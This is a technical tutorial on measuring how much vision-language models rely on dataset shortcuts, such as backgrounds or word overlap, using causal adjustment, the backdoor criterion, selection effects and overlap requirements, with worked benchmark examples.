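# Estimating how much vision-language models rely on dataset shortcuts, with causal adjustment for confounders

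## Shortcuts, confounders and accuracy with one variable held fixed

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and returns an answer, a label or a similarity score. Researchers usually judge such a model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test examples with known answers. That accuracy can be misleading when the benchmark contains a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the dataset but is not what the task is meant to test. Causal adjustment estimates how much a shortcut changes a trained model's accuracy. It compares test examples where the shortcut helps with examples where it hurts, and corrects for other differences between the two groups.

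VLMs come in two main designs. CLIP-family models encode an image and a sentence separately and score how well they match. To classify a photo, a tester writes a sentence for each candidate label ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and picks the label whose sentence scores highest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no training on the task. Generative VLMs such as GPT-4o take an image and a question and write a reply, and *Seeing without Looking* (2026) defines VLMs this way. Testers give them multiple-choice or open questions. For either design, the tester can score each example's correctness (S) as 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not. Accuracy is the share of examples with S = 1.

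### Shortcuts in published benchmarks

Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) is a test in which a model picks one of four sentence-long answers to a question about an image. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond*, counted how many sequences of up to three words each option shared with the question. The correct option shared more than any wrong one in 66.29% of the examples. Some wrong option shared more in 29.16%, and the few remaining examples were ties. Choosing the option with the most shared sequences therefore gives 66.29% accuracy without any training, compared with 25% for guessing. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how benchmark builders make wrong options. An automatic procedure reuses answers to other questions and picks ones unlike the right answer, without using the image.

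The label bias in NLVR2 is harder to spot. This benchmark asks whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. Its builders gave each annotator four related image pairs and asked for a sentence that was true of two pairs and false of the other two. Nearly every sentence therefore appears with both labels, so its wording alone doesn't reveal the label. But the annotators chose which pairs would be the true ones, and they did not choose at random. *NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis* (Suhr and Artzi, 2019) examined the 33,866 image pairs that occur twice in the training data. Random labelling would give about half of them the same label both times, but 62.8% did. Of the 345 pairs that occur three times, 37.1% had the same label throughout, against an expected 25%. A model could in principle learn which image pairs look likely to be labelled true and ignore the sentence.

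The size of a shortcut in a dataset is a poor guide to how much a given model uses it. Suhr and Artzi calculated that a rule that always gives an image pair its majority label would score 83.53% on the development set. This is an upper bound, since it assumes perfect knowledge of the bias and counts every pair that occurs only once as correct. VisualBERT and LXMERT, two models of the time, fell far short of exploiting the bias this fully. VisualBERT scored 69.1% on development examples whose image pair always carries the same label, and 66.0% on those whose pair carries both labels, where the images alone cannot determine the answer. LXMERT scored 76.4% and 74.0%. These differences of about 3 and 2 points nearly disappear on one of the two test sets.

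Familiar backgrounds are probably the best-known shortcut. Polar bears usually appear on snow, so snow predicts "polar bear". The CounterAnimal dataset divides natural photographs of 45 kinds of animal into a common group, such as polar bears on snow, and a counter group, such as polar bears on dirt. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) found that a CLIP model was 15.0 percentage points more accurate on the common group than on the counter group.

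To study a shortcut quantitatively, a tester labels each test example with a shortcut variable (B), which is "aligned" if the shortcut points to the right answer and "conflicting" if it points away from it. In VCR, an example is aligned when the correct option overlaps most with the question and conflicting when a wrong option does. The observed gap is accuracy on aligned examples minus accuracy on conflicting ones, without adjusting for confounders.

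Terminology in this field is loose. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation between an irrelevant feature and the answer "spurious", and calls it a shortcut only once a model relies on it. It is simpler to treat the shortcut as a property of the data and reliance as a property of the model, since NLVR2 shows that a shortcut can exist in the data when models rely on it very little. The survey also usefully distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, like polar bears on snow, from those introduced by the way people collect or label the data, as in NLVR2.

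### Newer and larger models

The reassuring 2019 results for NLVR2 do not hold generally. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 publicly available models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. Two of their benchmarks have known shortcuts. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the person's gender is the shortcut because blond men are rare in the data. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each image shows a car pasted onto an urban or rural background with an added object, such as a traffic light or a cow, so the background and the object are both shortcuts. They report worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut values where it does worst.

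General ability gave models only weak protection against shortcuts. Three models that scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Larger models did better mainly on UrbanCars images whose background and added object both agreed with the car. Across the models, the rank correlation between parameter count and performance was 0.52 on those images and only 0.16 on images where both contradicted the car.

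All 194 models are CLIP-style, none is proprietary, and none has more than 3.6 billion parameters. The evidence for generative models is more piecemeal but supports the same conclusion. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* collects 124 types of spurious correlation from GPT-4o's errors on real question-answering benchmarks. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tests eleven VLMs on four versions of its questions about the same 540 images, and every model does worse on the version that must be answered from the image. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) studies 40 open generative models. Among the 18 used to develop its measure, the models that relied more on scene context in edited photos were also more likely to report absent objects in unedited ones.

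A low score on one group of examples doesn't identify the cause. A model may do badly on blond men because it uses gender as a cue for hair colour, because short hair shows less colour, or both. Causes are easier to separate in UrbanCars because its builders chose the backgrounds. In most test photos, background, lighting and framing are correlated.

### The animal example

Suppose a VLM has to name the animal in a photo. B is aligned when the animal is in its usual habitat and conflicting when it is somewhere unusual. Wildlife photographers mostly contribute photos of animals in their usual habitat, and they use long lenses, so the animal fills the frame. Passers-by with phones contribute photos of animals in unusual places, such as a fox in a car park or a deer on a beach, and the animal is usually small in the frame. Animals that take up more of the frame are easier to name, whatever the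 background.

Accuracy will be higher on the aligned photos than on the conflicting ones, but most of the aligned photos also show large animals. The observed gap therefore mixes the effect of habitat with the effect of size, and it would be above zero even for a model whose answers did not depend on the background. If the unusual settings were mostly zoos, where visitors stand close, size would instead favour the conflicting photos and the observed gap would understate the effect of habitat.

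There is decent evidence that size matters in this way. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) sorted questions about text in photographs by how much of the image the relevant text filled. LLaVA-1.5, an open generative model, answered 50.65% correctly when the text covered at least 5% of the image and 39.38% when it covered less than 0.5%. Adding an enlarged crop of the relevant region raised its accuracy on the small texts to 69.95%. The same kind of crop raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.76% to 75.63%. Besides enlarging the text, a crop directs the model to the right place, but the researchers found that the models' attention was already concentrated there. The tests used words rather than animals and the models are no longer new, so the exact figures should not be carried over to the animal example.

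Rubinstein and colleagues ran a test close to the animal example on CounterAnimal, under the heading "Spurious or Simply Hard?". They cut each animal out of its photo, put it on plain grey and enlarged the result. The gap between common and counter photos fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, but it should have disappeared if backgrounds explained all of it. They conclude that the common photos may be easier by some 8 to 10 points for other reasons. They also tried AlphaCLIP, a variant that receives the animal's outline as an extra input, and the gap fell only from 17.0 points to 15.2. This is weaker evidence, since AlphaCLIP still receives the background. The grey-background test doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of habitat either, because enlarging the cut-outs also evens out the animals' apparent size. Some of the 6.5-point drop may therefore be due to size.

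### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph is a diagram of assumptions about what affects what. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The animal example has four variables and four arrows:

source → B → S

source → size → S

The tester wants to know the effect shown by the arrow from B to S. The graph also contains a second route, from B back to the source of the photo and then through size to S. The source is a confounder (Z), a variable that makes B and S vary together even if B has no effect on S. Here it does so because it is a common cause of both. Holding the right variables constant closes the second route, and the backdoor criterion is the rule for finding those variables.

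Many machine-learning papers instead use "confounder" to mean the shortcut feature, such as the snow behind the polar bear. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* advises against this and keeps the word for its causal meaning. In the survey's example of bird photos, the bird's characteristics affect both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird. That common cause explains why the background predicts the label, but it does not by itself explain why a model is right more often on some photos than on others. Explaining that requires the common causes of B and S, such as the source of the photo.

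The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for setting a variable as opposed to observing it. In his account every variable gets its value from a function of its direct causes and of outside factors, written u. For the animals, with the source taken as given:

B = f_B(source, u_B)

size = f_size(source, u_size)

S = f_S(B, size, u_S)

The intervention do(B = b) deletes the function for B, puts the constant b in its place, and leaves the other functions as they were. *Intuitionistic j-Do-Calculus in Topos Causal Models* (2025) restates Pearl's general definition: if M is the original model, the modified model M_x keeps every function except those for the variables X, which now have the fixed value x. Probabilities after an intervention are then ordinary probabilities in the modified model. *Causal analysis, Correlation-Response and Dynamic cavity* (2015) quotes Pearl's formula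 for this:

P_M(y | do(x)) = P_{M_x}(y)

On the graph, the operation removes every arrow into the variable, as *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains. In the animal example, it removes only the arrow from source to B.

P(S=1 | B=aligned) is the model's accuracy on the photos that happen to show the animal's usual habitat. Wildlife photographers took a larger share of these photos than of the whole test set, so large animals are also more common in them. P(S=1 | do(B=aligned)), the interventional accuracy, is the accuracy the model would have if every animal in the test set were in its usual habitat and everything the habitat does not affect stayed the same. The fox from the car park would be in a wood, but it would still be far off and small. If the wood also made the picture darker, the darkness would count as part of the effect, because the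 habitat caused it. The adjusted gap is the estimated difference between the interventional accuracies for B=aligned and B=conflicting.

The two quantities can differ as much as any two probabilities can. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) uses a case in which U is a common cause of X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. Suppose X and Y both copy U, and U equals 1 with probability p. Whenever X is 1, Y is also 1, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 1. Setting X to 1 doesn't change U, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = p. With the photos, one source might supply only large animals in their usual habitat, all of which the model names correctly, and the other only small animals in unusual places, all of which it gets wrong. The observed accuracy gap would be 100 points, but moving the animals would not change the model's accuracy.

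### Three questions with one vocabulary

Papers about shortcuts use these same terms for three different investigations, and a result from one is easily mistaken for a result from another.

Much of the literature is about training models to ignore a correlation. After finding the overlap in VCR, Wang and colleagues generated new answer options and images and trained models on them. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a pre-training method meant to produce image representations that do not vary with the background. To test it, the researchers train a classifier on pairs such as ptarmigan and prairie chicken, with each species in only one kind of setting, and then test it with the settings swapped. Some training methods use the formulas of causal adjustment. A better score after such training is evidence that the method works, but it does not measure how many points the shortcut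 added to the original model's score.

Finding out how a correlation in the training data affected a model requires comparing models trained on different data, which relabelling test photos cannot replace. Sarridis and colleagues found seven groups of models that differed in training data but shared family, image resolution and patch size (the size of the squares into which a model cuts an image). Larger and better-curated datasets tended to go with higher worst-group accuracy. The study also attributes a 25-point difference on UrbanCars between models trained on two datasets of similar size to curation alone. This seems too strong, because those averages do not hold architecture constant. Confounding is as much a problem among models as among photographs. Over the whole collection, parameter count and worst-group accuracy on CelebA have a correlation of 0.48, but when only model size varied,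 the larger model did worse in 16 of 26 comparisons and averaged 0.56 points lower across all 26.

Interventional accuracy concerns how a feature of the test input affects a frozen model, one whose parameters no longer change. It does not concern how the model came to respond to habitat or how to correct that response. Mohammad and Younis test this effect experimentally. They erase an object from a photo, leave the things that usually accompany it, and ask the model whether the object is there. They then subtract the error rate for an unrelated absent object in the same edited image from the resulting error rate. With unedited test photos, the tester cannot set the feature directly, and other features that occur with it can distort the measured effect. Hirota (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, draws a causal graph of this problem for tests of gender bias. Objects and backgrounds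 correlate with gender in the photos and also affect the model's output, so they distort the measured effect of gender. To remove such a distortion by calculation, the tester has to decide which of those other features to hold constant.

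## Choosing the quantity and the variables to adjust for

Before adjusting for confounders, a tester has to decide what to estimate. This means choosing the values B can take, a rule for scoring answers, the population of test examples and the comparison to report. Which variables to hold constant depends partly on these choices.

### The values of B

Two values, aligned and conflicting, are enough for a shortcut like word overlap in VCR, where almost every question falls on one side or the other. With backgrounds it helps to add a neutral value, meaning a background that is no more typical of one candidate animal than of another, such as plain grey. The gap then splits into two parts:

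aligned − conflicting = (aligned − neutral) + (neutral − conflicting)

Accuracy on aligned backgrounds minus accuracy on neutral ones is how much the usual habitat helps the model. Accuracy on neutral backgrounds minus accuracy on conflicting ones is how much an unusual setting hurts it. This second difference is evidence of a shortcut only if the setting misleads the model by suggesting a different animal, as a beach might suggest a seal when the photo shows a deer. An unusual setting can also lower accuracy by hiding the animal, as undergrowth does.

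Here are made-up interventional accuracies for three models, each with a gap of 30 points between aligned and conflicting:

| Model | Usual habitat | Plain grey | Unusual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| C | 85% | 85% | 55% |

Model A is more accurate in the usual habitat than on plain grey. A grey background hides nothing, so model A is probably using the habitat as a cue. Model B is most accurate on grey and loses 25 points even in the usual habitat. A useful cue would not lower accuracy, so the scenery must be making recognition harder, which probably also explains part of the loss in unusual settings.

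Accuracy on plain grey doesn't show whether model C lost 30 points because the unusual settings misled it or because they hid the animal. The tester could add another neutral background that is as cluttered as the car parks and beaches but typical of no animal. Accuracy near 85% on it would suggest that the unusual settings mislead model C, and accuracy near 55% would suggest that they mostly hide the animal. Wrong answers can also help distinguish the two, because a misled model should tend to name the animal that belongs in the setting, while a model that can't make out the animal should spread its errors more widely.

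A model may do worse on cut-outs placed on grey canvases simply because they look odd. The grey-background test by Rubinstein and colleagues also changed the animals' apparent size, so it does not supply a clean neutral value. Few natural test photos have plain backgrounds, so testers will usually have to create them by editing.

### Scoring, population and contrast

Before looking at the results, the tester should fix a rule for scoring replies that are not clearly right or wrong. A generative VLM may call a fox "a canine", name two animals or decline to answer. If such replies are more common for unusual settings, a strict rule will produce a larger gap than a lenient one.

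An average effect depends on which examples are averaged. Suppose that moving animals from unusual settings to their usual habitats raises accuracy by 20 points for small animals and by 4 points for large ones. The adjusted gap is then 12 points in a test set with equal numbers of each, and 16 points in one where three-quarters of the animals are small. Averaging over the whole test set is the natural default, but someone who plans to use the model on trail-camera photos may prefer to weight the two effects by the mix of sizes in those photos.

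A tester can compare the two interventional accuracies by subtracting or by dividing. Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* gives both measures. They can rank models differently. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% when the background changes from aligned to conflicting, and another's falls from 40% to 30%. The more accurate model has the larger drop in points (15 against 10) but the smaller ratio (1.20 against 1.33). If the tester divides error rates instead, the more accurate model looks far worse, because its errors multiply by 2.5 and the other's by 1.17. It is best to report both accuracies with the adjusted gap, so that readers can work out the ratios.

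The gap is also a net figure. If the usual habitat raises accuracy by 12 points, it may change 12% of the answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, or it may change 20% from wrong to right and 8% from right to wrong. The gap can therefore be zero even when a model's answers often depend on the background.

### The backdoor criterion

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gives a rule for choosing the adjustment set from a causal graph without cycles. For the effect of B on S, a set of variables Z satisfies the backdoor criterion if:

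1. no variable in Z is a descendant of B, which means a variable that B affects directly or through other variables;
2. Z blocks every path between B and S that has an arrow into B.

A path is any series of connected arrows, whichever way they point. Whether Z blocks it depends on how the arrows meet at each variable on the path.

In a chain, such as source → size → S, the arrows run in one direction through the middle variable. Knowing the source helps predict correctness because it helps predict size. Once the tester compares only photos with animals of the same size, this route no longer links source to correctness. So including the middle variable in Z blocks the chain.

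In a fork, such as B ← source → size, the middle variable affects both of its neighbours. Habitat and size vary together because both depend on who took the photo. Comparing only photos from the same source removes that association, so a fork is also blocked when its middle variable is in Z.

A collider is a variable on a path where two arrows meet head to head. Unlike other variables on the path, it blocks the path when Z contains neither it nor any of its descendants. Adding one of them to Z can open the path. Pearl's overview illustrates this with two independent coin tosses. If we know that at least one came up tails, we can infer that if the first was heads, the second was tails. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

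One blocked point is enough to block a whole path.

### Deriving the adjustment formula

If Z satisfies the backdoor criterion, the tester can calculate interventional accuracy from ordinary test results. The derivation begins by splitting the test set into groups with the same value of Z:

P(S=1 | do(B=b)) = Σ_z P(S=1 | do(B=b), Z=z) P(Z=z | do(B=b))

This line is the law of total probability and needs no causal assumption. The next line replaces the distribution of Z after the intervention with its distribution in the test set:

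= Σ_z P(S=1 | do(B=b), Z=z) P(Z=z)

The replacement is valid because Z contains no descendant of B. Moving the fox to a wood does not change who took the photo, or how large the fox is in it. The final line replaces setting B with observing it:

= Σ_z P(S=1 | B=b, Z=z) P(Z=z)

This is valid because Z blocks every backdoor path. Among photos with the same Z, B and S are associated only through B's effect on S, so S has the same distribution in photos where B happens to equal b as it would if someone set B to b.

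Pearl's 1995 paper justifies the last two lines with formal rules for exchanging observations and interventions. In *The Effects of Interventions*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) derive the same formula for a graph where Z is the direct cause of the treatment, by identifying which probabilities are the same in the original model and in one where nothing affects the treatment. They point out the tacit assumption that the intervention has no side effects, such as a drug working differently on people who take it against their will. The formula also requires overlap, because P(S=1 | B=b, Z=z) is undefined if the test set has no examples with B=b and Z=z.

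Ordinary accuracy has almost the same form:

P(S=1 | B=b) = Σ_z P(S=1 | B=b, Z=z) P(Z=z | B=b)

Ordinary accuracy and the adjustment formula differ only in how they weight the accuracy for each animal size. Ordinary accuracy on aligned photos uses each size's share of those photos, which gives large animals more weight. The adjustment formula uses each size's share of the whole test set, for both aligned and conflicting photos.

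Changing the weights can reverse a conclusion. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe a drug study with 357 men and 343 women. Among the men, 93% of those who took the drug recovered, compared with 87% of those who did not. Among the women, the figures were 73% and 69%. Weighting these rates by the numbers of men and women in the study gives recovery rates of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it, a benefit of 5 percentage points. The combined totals, which are not weighted this way, wrongly suggest that the drug does harm.

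### The animal example

The graph for the animal photos has one backdoor path:

B ← source → size → S

Source is the middle of a fork and size is the middle of a chain, so holding either one constant blocks the path. Neither is a descendant of B. The tester can therefore adjust for source, size or both. *The Effects of Interventions* gives a medical example with the same structure. Socioeconomic status affects both a patient's weight and whether the patient takes a drug, and weight affects recovery. The study did not record socioeconomic status, but adjusting for weight is enough.

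Size is not a common cause of habitat and correctness, so it is not a confounder under some definitions. Adjusting for such a variable can still remove the bias if the variable lies on the backdoor path, according to a guide to control variables on Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, a blog hosted at the University of California, Los Angeles.

Now suppose that passers-by also take blurrier photos, and that blur makes animals harder to name. The graph gains another route from source to correctness:

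B ← source → blur → S

Adjusting for size leaves this path open. A fox in a car park will tend to be blurrier than an equally large fox in a wood, so the adjusted gap will overstate the effect of habitat. Adjusting for source still works, and so does adjusting for size and blur together. Adjusting for size alone was enough before only because the graph lacked an arrow. Pearl stresses that a graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out an effect, while an arrow only allows for one. He concedes in his 1995 paper that we usually cannot test these assumptions with observational data.

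Testers who have recorded more than one candidate adjustment set can partly check them by comparing the results. All sets that satisfy the criterion must give the same interventional accuracy, apart from sampling error. If adjusting for source gives a gap of 5 points and adjusting for size gives a gap of 11, and sampling error doesn't explain the difference, then at least one set is insufficient and the graph that implied both were sufficient is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both sets could miss the same confounder.

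Species complicates the example in a less obvious way. Elephants fill more of the frame than foxes, and some species are easier to name than others at any size. Size then has two causes, source and species, and is a collider on this path:

B ← source → size ← species → S

This path is blocked when nothing is held constant, but adjusting for size opens it. If a passer-by's photo and a professional's photo show equally large animals, the passer-by's is more likely to be an elephant, because the professional's lens would have enlarged even a fox. The tester still needs to adjust for size to block the original path, unless they adjust for source instead, so they should adjust for size and species together.

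### Usual candidates on VLM benchmarks

The correct label nearly always belongs in the adjustment set. Benchmarks usually define B by comparing a feature with the correct answer. In CelebA, a woman's photo is aligned if her hair is blond and conflicting if it is not. The label therefore affects B by definition, and it also affects correctness whenever a model recognises some answers better than others or tends to give one answer when uncertain. With the label held fixed, setting B means changing the feature, such as the background of an animal photo, while the animal stays the same.

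Using the recorded label causes problems when the background influenced the annotator. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, treat an image's pixels as the cause of the label an annotator gives it. Their running example is a data set of sea turtles, mostly against blue water, and tortoises in varied surroundings. If an annotator calls an unclear animal a sea turtle because of the water, the recorded label is partly a consequence of the background. Adjusting for that label would break the rule against adjusting for descendants of B, and scoring against it would reward a model for making the annotator's mistake. This problem does not arise for clear photos, where the recorded label matches the true species.

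Question type belongs in the adjustment set when, for example, counting questions are harder than yes-or-no questions and the shortcut is more common in one type. Adjusting for it is usually safe if the shortcut is overlap between the question and the answer options, because the question comes before the options. It is not safe when the shortcut is the question's own wording. If "how many" tends to go with the answer "two", question type is part of the definition of B, and holding it constant may leave too little variation to study.

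Object size belongs in the adjustment set when it depends on the source of the photo, as in the animal example, but not when the background affects it. For example, a photographer who finds a deer on a beach may step back to show more of the beach, which makes the deer smaller in the photo. Part of the background's effect then runs through size. The tester has to decide which explanation better describes how the photos were taken. If both apply, adjusting for source is safer.

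Image source is the website, photographer or older dataset that an image came from. Adjusting for it can block several paths at once, including those through unmeasured features such as blur. The tester should include it when sources differ in both difficulty and share of aligned examples. If source affects B but has no other connection with correctness, adjusting for it removes no bias and wastes data by splitting the test set into smaller groups.

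A long answer option has more chances to share words with the question, so text length can affect whether a VCR-style example is aligned. Length may also affect how hard the question is, so the tester should adjust for the lengths of the question and options, including how the length of the correct option compares with the lengths of the wrong ones. If the shortcut is added text, such as a misleading caption, total length is a consequence of B, and the tester should adjust for the length of the original text instead.

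Adjusting for everything that existed before B took its value is not a safe default. Pearl warns that some of these variables can increase bias, and Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice gives the case of a variable that correlates with both treatment and outcome and is nevertheless a "bad control". A photo's number of likes could be such a variable. Suppose that well-known photographers get more likes and mostly work in usual habitats, and that sharp photos also get more likes and are easier for the model. Suppose too that the well-known photographers' photos are no sharper than other people's. Likes are then a collider:

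B ← photographer → likes ← sharpness → S

The path causes no bias unless the tester adjusts for likes. If the tester does, an obscure photographer's picture with many likes is probably sharper than a famous photographer's picture with the same number, so the comparison favours the conflicting photos.

### Consequences of B and S

A mediator is a variable on a causal path from B to S. For example, brightness is a mediator if a woodland habitat darkens the picture and so makes the animal harder to name. Adjusting for brightness would remove that part of the habitat's effect. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell illustrate this mistake with a drug that affects recovery partly by changing blood pressure. When no other variable affects who takes the drug, the unadjusted comparison is correct, and adjusting for blood pressure introduces an error.

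Model confidence is an especially bad variable to adjust for. A model may be less confident about a fox because the fox is in a car park, so confidence is a descendant of B. Suppose the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated on both aligned and conflicting photos, so that in each group it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Accuracy at each level of confidence is then the same in both groups, and the formula gives an adjusted gap of zero, even if changing the background would halve the model's accuracy.

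The same objection applies to the length of the model's reply, ratings of its explanation, and many measures of "difficulty". If the tester defines a hard photo as one that other VLMs get wrong, and those VLMs use the same shortcut, the background partly determines the difficulty score. Difficulty ratings by people who saw the whole photo may have the same flaw, since people also find animals in odd places harder to name. Size, blur and species are better choices because the tester can measure them without considering the background or anyone's success at the task.

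This rule applies only to the adjustment formula. Pearl's 1995 paper describes other methods that use variables affected by the treatment, but they require several stages of calculation and further assumptions about the graph.

### Selection by correctness or by a filter

Dropping examples from a test set conditions on whatever determined which examples stayed, even if that variable never appears in a formula. If B affects which examples stay, or shares causes with that selection, the gap measured on the remaining examples can be biased.

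Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured a selection effect of this kind in text-only language models. Researchers want to know whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Pan and Pan gave models arithmetic problems with several linked steps, changed one intermediate value, and checked whether the model's answer changed to the new correct result, which they call compliance. Some earlier analyses restricted such tests to problems that the model had originally answered correctly.

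Let A be 1 if the model complies and 0 if not, and let C be 1 if its original answer was correct. The average of A over the correct cases is E[AC] / E[C], where E means the average over all problems. Subtracting the average over all problems gives the selection gap:

E[AC] / E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A]E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C=1)

This follows from algebra alone, whatever the causes are. The gap is zero only if compliance and correctness are uncorrelated, which includes the case where every answer is correct. GLM-5.3, the model that Pan and Pan tested most heavily, complied on 507 of 1,000 problems, including 299 of the 515 it had originally answered correctly. Compliance was therefore 50.7% overall but 58.1% among the correct cases, a gap of 7.4 points. The three other models with less than perfect accuracy had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the confidence intervals for the two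 smallest gaps include zero.

Such a gap has two likely causes. Hard problems may lower both correctness and compliance, so keeping only the correct cases leaves mostly easier problems. Correctness may also be a collider, because a model can reach the right answer either by following its reasoning or by taking a shortcut. Pan and Pan detected no shortcut use in the main experiments, although their detector would miss a model that silently used a correct hint.

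To examine difficulty, Pan and Pan grouped the problems by the number of operations that could be edited. Differences between these groups accounted for 42.8% of the gap for GLM-5.3 and 21.9% for deepseek-v4-flash, although the interval for the deepseek-v4-flash estimate, from −39.0% to 112.2%, is too wide for it to be of much use. As Pan and Pan note, these shares are descriptive and do not measure how much of the gap difficulty caused. When they grouped the GLM-5.3 problems by how far the edit moved the correct answer, the share was 26.6%. The number of operations is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since GLM-5.3 complied more often on problems with 11 operations than on those with 3 to 8.

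The experiments used arithmetic without images, so the percentages don't apply directly to VLMs, but the algebra does. A small side experiment shows why selection matters for shortcuts in particular. Pan and Pan told deepseek-v4-pro to rely on a stated value that was wrong. In all 12 informative cases, it followed that value and answered incorrectly. Keeping only correct answers would have removed all of these cases, and so all evidence of the reliance. Discarding replies that a program cannot parse is a milder form of selection. In the main experiments, it changed the gaps by 0.12 to 0.81 points compared with scoring those replies as failures.

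Selecting examples based on a model's errors can also bias estimates. SpuriVerse starts from mistakes by GPT-4o, which is a sensible way to find shortcuts, but examples chosen because GPT-4o failed on them cannot give an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

Builders of VLM benchmarks often give a text-only model the questions without the images and drop those it answers correctly, so that the remaining questions require the image. This filter can distort the gap for a shortcut in the text, such as word overlap. Both overlap and general knowledge help the text-only model, so an aligned question that remains despite its overlap is probably hard to guess in other ways.

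Suppose that half the questions in a benchmark are aligned and half are conflicting, and that half of each group are easy to guess from general knowledge. The text-only model correctly answers 90% of the questions that are both aligned and easy, 50% of those that are only one or the other, and 10% of those that are neither. After the questions it answers correctly are filtered out, easy questions make up 17% of the aligned group and 36% of the conflicting group. A VLM that ignores overlap and scores 90% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones would have scored 75% on both groups before filtering. On the filtered benchmark, it scores 65% on aligned questions and 71% on conflicting ones, which makes overlap appear to lower its accuracy.

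The size of this distortion depends on how the text-only model works. If overlap and general knowledge each gave the model an independent chance of success, the filter would leave the same mix of easy and hard questions in both groups, and the VLM's gap would stay at zero. A builder cannot simply assume that these chances are independent. Adjusting for how easy the questions are to guess would also remove the distortion, as long as the measure of ease does not depend on overlap.

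A shortcut in the image, such as the background, is less vulnerable to this problem because the text-only model never receives it, so it cannot affect which questions that model answers correctly. The filter still limits the results to questions that are hard to guess. The correct answer may affect both alignment and the text-only model's success, which is another reason to include it in the adjustment set.

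Pan and Pan recommend evaluating all cases whenever every outcome is observable. This is usually easy for a frozen VLM, because the tester can also run the model on the dropped questions if the builder has released them. The text-only model's result can stay in the data as a record of what the filter would have removed. For a text shortcut, the result should not go into the adjustment set, because it is a consequence of B.

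## Labelling the test set and covering every combination

The estimate needs a table with one row per test example. Each row holds the model's answer, the correct answer, B and every variable in the adjustment set. For the fox in the car park, the model's answer might be "dog", the correct answer "fox", B "conflicting", the source "passer-by" and the size 4% of the frame.

The tester needs access only to the model's answers, not its weights or training data, and doesn't retrain anything, so the method also works on proprietary models. B and the confounders describe the examples, so one labelled test set works for any number of models. Sarridis and colleagues, for instance, used the same group labels for all 194 of their models.

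### Overlap

The adjustment formula requires overlap, which statisticians also call positivity. *Regression and Causality* (2020) states it as a probability above zero of each treatment in every confounder group. In the notation used here:

P(B=b | Z=z) > 0 for every z in the population

The sample itself must also contain both aligned and conflicting examples for every z. Suppose that source is the only variable to adjust for, and that 1,000 animal photos divide like this:

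| Source | Usual habitat | Unusual setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographers | 400 photos, 90% correct | no photos |
| Passers-by | 100 photos, 75% correct | 500 photos, 65% correct |

Wildlife photographers took 40% of the photos, so the interventional accuracy for the usual habitat is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 75% = 81%. For unusual settings it is 0.4x + 0.6 × 65%, where x is the model's accuracy on wildlife photographers' pictures of animals in unusual settings. The test set has no such pictures, so x could be anything from 0% to 100%. The interventional accuracy for unusual settings could therefore be anything from 39% to 79%, and the adjusted gap anything from 2 to 42 points. Adding photos to the other three cells would not narrow these ranges.

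A cell can be empty by chance or because its combination cannot occur. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (2021) calls the first kind practical and the second structural. For example, the cell for foxes in car parks may be empty only because no wildlife photographer happened to submit such a photo, whereas the cell for live whales swimming in woods is empty because no one could take one.

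Adjusting for too many variables can also leave cells empty. In CelebA, hair colour and gender together determine B, so a tester who adjusts for both has only one value of B in each group and nothing to compare it with. The same happens with the animals if the tester adjusts for both species and habitat.

The number of cells is the product of the number of values each variable can take, which gives four cells in CelebA and eight in UrbanCars. Even with so few variables, real datasets have very different numbers of images in each cell. In *MAVias*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues report that the UrbanCars training images of urban cars include 3,610 with both an urban background and an urban object, but only 10 with neither. They also split the test photos of ImageNet9, a nine-class subset of ImageNet, by whether they contained features that appeared to help a model. Several classes had fewer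 than four photos without any such feature, so they used edited versions of the test set instead.

### Filling or avoiding an empty cell

Collecting more examples is the best remedy for a chance gap because the tester is still estimating the same quantity. The tester would look for wildlife photographers' pictures of animals in car parks and on beaches, and keep that source's original 40% weight. The new photos should resemble what those photographers would ordinarily submit. Photos from a search engine may be unusually clear, which would make the cell look too easy.

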